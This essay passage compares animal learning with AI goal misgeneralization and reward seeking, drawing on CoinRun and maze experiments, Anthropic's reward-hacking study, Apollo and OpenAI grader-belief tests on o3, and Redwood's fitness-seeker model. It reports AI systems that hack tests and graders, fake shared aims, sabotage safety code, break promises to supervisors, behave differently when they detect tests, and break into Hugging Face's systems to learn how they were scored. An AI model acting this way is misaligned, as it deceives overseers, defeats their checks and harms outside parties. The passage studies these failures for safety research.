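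Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent that ignores coins misses 41 per cent of the ones that have moved. It then loses 0.02 × 0.41 × 10, or about 0.08 points a level on average. Training can act on even that small penalty. If the coin never moves, there is no penalty, so more of the same training puts no pressure on the agent to change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere.

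A little variety in training does not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese at varying places near the corner. These mice still used the corner as a guide unless the region containing the cheese was quite large.

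In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. The researchers then made the agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the way such networks learn, much as a pigeon's own tendencies affect how it responds to a lit key.

The CoinRun agent had a separate value estimate, which its training algorithm used to improve its choice of actions. This estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials, leaving the position with the highest estimated value. The part of the network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated value. Balleine's rats were similarly inconsistent between the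 lever and the food dish.

### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues also ran the experiment with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues use as an example. The agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Sometimes it started trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and continued until the game ended.

This looks a lot like Mill's miser, except that the miser is still learning, so his estimate of what money is worth could in principle fall. The agent had stopped learning before the test, so nothing could correct its interest in keys. The reward was also correct throughout, unlike in the failure Marklund and colleagues studied, where the reward itself gave credit for the means.

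Language models can show something similar without any such training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded every time in a grid where it needed a key to get through a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced where the agent went. The agent was following a written prompt, so it had probably learned from text, rather than from reward in these grids, that keys are worth having.

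### Cheating that spreads

The agent that ran past the coin scored badly on its own reward, whereas a system that hacks its reward scores well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a model trained to predict text and taught it some ways of cheating on programming tests. They then trained it by reward on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing tasks on which those cheats worked.

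The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious plans, and it pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful ones. When they asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

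MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same as before, so the description must have changed what the model learned from them.

Because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in other experiments. Misconduct rose when models began to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as those that never hacked.

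One explanation is that people who cheat deliberately in the model's training text are often dishonest in other ways too, so rewarding the model for cheating may make it more dishonest in general. If the prompt permits cheating, cheating no longer implies a dishonest character. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers a more mechanical explanation, in which the model learns to cheat when the prompt permits it, and that permission is absent when people use the model.

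Two small models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fit the mechanical explanation. They hacked nearly every time when the prompt contained a sentence encouraging it, and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence. *Shallow Beliefs* also supports this explanation. It trained a model on invented documents so that the model believed hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably, but the misconduct still spread. If permission worked by changing the model's opinion of cheating, the belief should have limited the spread. However, the documents may have changed what the model said about hacking more than how it understood its own conduct.

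The children who drew with felt-tip pens also responded to more than the reward, since the same certificate had a different effect when they expected it. But the proposed explanation was that the children made inferences about their own motives. Inoculation can work without such inferences if training only links a behaviour to the prompt that accompanied it.

Reward training can also make models exploit flaws in tasks unlike those they trained on. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased such exploits, averaged across models, on all but one of the evaluations. More reinforcement learning does not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in small simulated worlds, it did not correct language models that pursued a proxy reward.

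### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model could cheat in order to get a high score, or only because it has learned a few tricks that work. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the automatic graders that score their work. They then checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

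They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain style of code while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy uses style f, G is the grader and D is the other party, the measure is

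gap = R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − R(G wants not-f, D wants f)

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other party. Both parties have to appear because models in early trials with only one party assumed that the others would agree with it, so a model could have adopted the grader's style to please its users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, then tried to detect which party it was. This mostly worked, but on three of the four tests a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. They also measured two models that had learned to tamper with coding tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded them for passing. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the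 other.

They then applied the method to four training stages of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. These versions had received no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between the other parties changed much less.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool.

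| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds that a model would break a promise. Late in training, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. Before reading any of the documents, the late model already broke promises about as often as it did when it believed finishing was rewarded, so the documents mainly made it honest when it thought honesty would score well. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the effect of the models' beliefs about the grader was again small early in training and large later.

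Longer training made o3 more responsive to what it believed about its reward, the opposite of what Adams's rats would have suggested. After long training, the rats kept pressing a lever for food even when the food had become worthless to them. The comparison isn't exact, because Adams changed the value of the reward, while Højmark and colleagues changed what would earn it. A rat at a lever can also do well by repeating one action, while a model that faces thousands of different tasks needs a strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards.

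The results also count against a strong reading of Turner's argument that training by reward usually won't make a system pursue reward. But they fit his caveat that training can strengthen an interest in reward if thoughts about reward are already helping to produce the behaviour. A language model can have such thoughts from the start because it was pretrained on text about graders.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also relies on invented documents to change a model's beliefs. Such documents failed in *Shallow Beliefs*, which suggests that the change can be superficial. A superficial change would be more likely to hide an effect than to create one, so it is a better reason to distrust a small gap than a large one. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions might absorb the documents better, and concluded that this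 did not explain the trend. But their test can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's early explanation, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the exercises.

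METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood and reached a different conclusion. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible. They soon found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would check their method, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

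These agents kept working towards a passing score. They could have stopped once they had the right answer if that was all they wanted, or reported that the exercise was impossible if they wanted to do it as its developers intended. Their behaviour is closer to pursuing a grader's approval than to pursuing a proxy such as the end of a level.

However, some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it already expected to fail, as some did. METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, and so as closely related as possible, but Hamilton's rule would explain their helping only if the help had spread the tendency to help. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and it relied on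 what agents wrote while reasoning, which may not always reveal what caused their actions.

### Which motives training would keep

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research have proposed a *behavioral selection model*, which predicts an AI's motives by identifying which ones would produce behaviour that training preserves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that three kinds of motive could all score about equally well. The AI might want to score well, or want something very close to that. It might have a longer-term goal, such as power after its release, and score well to achieve it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together lead it to score well. These resemble the kinds of people that selection might eventually produce if technology stood still.

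The three motives score equally well, so the score does not favour any of them. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies to every task, because every task then strengthens it. An AI with a distant aim also needs to reason that it should stop seeking a high score if this no longer serves the aim. Training never requires that reasoning, so it may weaken. This gives the first kind of motive an advantage, though *Fitness-Seekers* stresses that an AI with that motive is far from certain to arise.

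The goal of "scoring well" also has several versions. An AI might want the most reward over a whole task, or the most return on its current action. The return at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is a reward and γ discounts later ones. Suppose γ is 0.5, and an action can bring either 3 points now or 5 points one step later. The first has the higher return, 3 against 2.5, but the second gives more reward over the whole task. When developers give one reward at the end of a task, as they usually do with language models, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, and training can't show which one the model has.

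*Fitness-Seekers* proposes a test that resembles the electrode experiments. Developers would honestly offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. Unlike Olds's rats, which received current whenever they pressed the lever, the AI would have to trust the offer. It might refuse even if it wanted reward, because it suspected that its developers would stop it and retrain it. Training against failures on this test might only teach the AI not to believe the offer.

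The trend reported by Højmark and colleagues fits the model's prediction, and the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents partly fits it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the bad behaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembling an interest in scoring well. The model is hard to refute, though, because it also allows for a patchwork of motives, which could produce almost any mixture of good and bad behaviour.

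### Where the comparison with animals stops

A language model begins reward training after learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing, whereas a laboratory rat begins training with tastes, reflexes and its own short experience. That writing includes ideas such as honesty, which training can build on, but also descriptions of graders, saboteurs and tests of AI. Learning from this material may be why rewarding one kind of cheating could bring out several kinds of misconduct in Anthropic's experiment.

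Learning from human writing doesn't make models choose goals the way people do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose their own goals in the same task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either settled on a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model hardly varied. Evidence about human motives is therefore weaker evidence about machines, even those that have learned from humans.

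A model may also detect that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt stated what a grader wanted, some models treated the statement as a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised one such test and wrote code in the style users preferred, which would have made it look well aligned. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

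Such findings depend on looking inside the model. Neuroscientists can do something similar with animals, as when Pereira and Morrell numbed parts of mother rats' brains, but they can't restore a rat to its state before training and try again, as AI developers can with a model. Researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so some of that reward had evidently depended on the representation.

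Retraining is most useful when the wrong goal earns the system less reward, as happened when an agent ignored a coin that had been moved. A model that seeks its grader's approval may lose no reward, however varied the tasks, because it always does what the grader approves of. Punishing it for a lie that the grader catches could teach it to value honesty, or just to recognise that kind of test. Developers could keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only for evaluation, but if they then trained the model to pass those checks too, passing them would no longer be independent evidence of its goals.

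### What biology predicted and what it missed

In CoinRun, the learner pursued a proxy in new conditions, as predicted. The prediction about means and ends also held in the game with keys. These experiments are better evidence about machines than contraception is, because the researchers could vary the suspected cause. They found that the wrong goal appears when it fits the training as well as the right one, and that a few examples can sometimes separate the two.

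The evidence on pursuit of reward resembles the animal cases less. The rats with electrodes discovered their reward by receiving it, and most rats offered cocaine and saccharin chose the saccharin. Neither result gives reason to expect a model whose honesty depends on what it has read about its grader. The sweetener cases also suggest that errors stay fairly close to the original target, since people who like sugar come to like sucralose, which is also sweet. The model that learned to cheat at programming went on to sabotage research, which is a much bigger step. Belyaev's claim that selection for tameness also changed the foxes' ears and coats is a closer parallel, but the evidence for it is disputed, and the spread from cheating to sabotage probably has a different cause.

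Stable attachment to the intended goal has been tested less. Agents that trained with coins in varied places did pursue the coin in new places, a modest success. The late version of o3 failed the honesty test, but it had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released model would have behaved. Anthropic's experiment suggests that success in conversation would not be enough to show that a model's attachment to the intended goal is stable.

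Biology did contribute ideas. Langosco and colleagues trace discussion of this kind of failure, and of the analogy with evolution, to at least 2016, before anyone had demonstrated the failure in a deep network. They cite Singh and colleagues' work with simulated creatures to explain why a network might learn a proxy.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a remedy by analogy with hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Similarly, if an AI wanted something unintended but harmless, its developers could provide it, so the AI would not need to escape their control to get it. Whether this would work depends on whether the AI's appetite has a limit, as hunger does. A model that always sought a higher score would be more like the rats that kept pressing Olds's lever.
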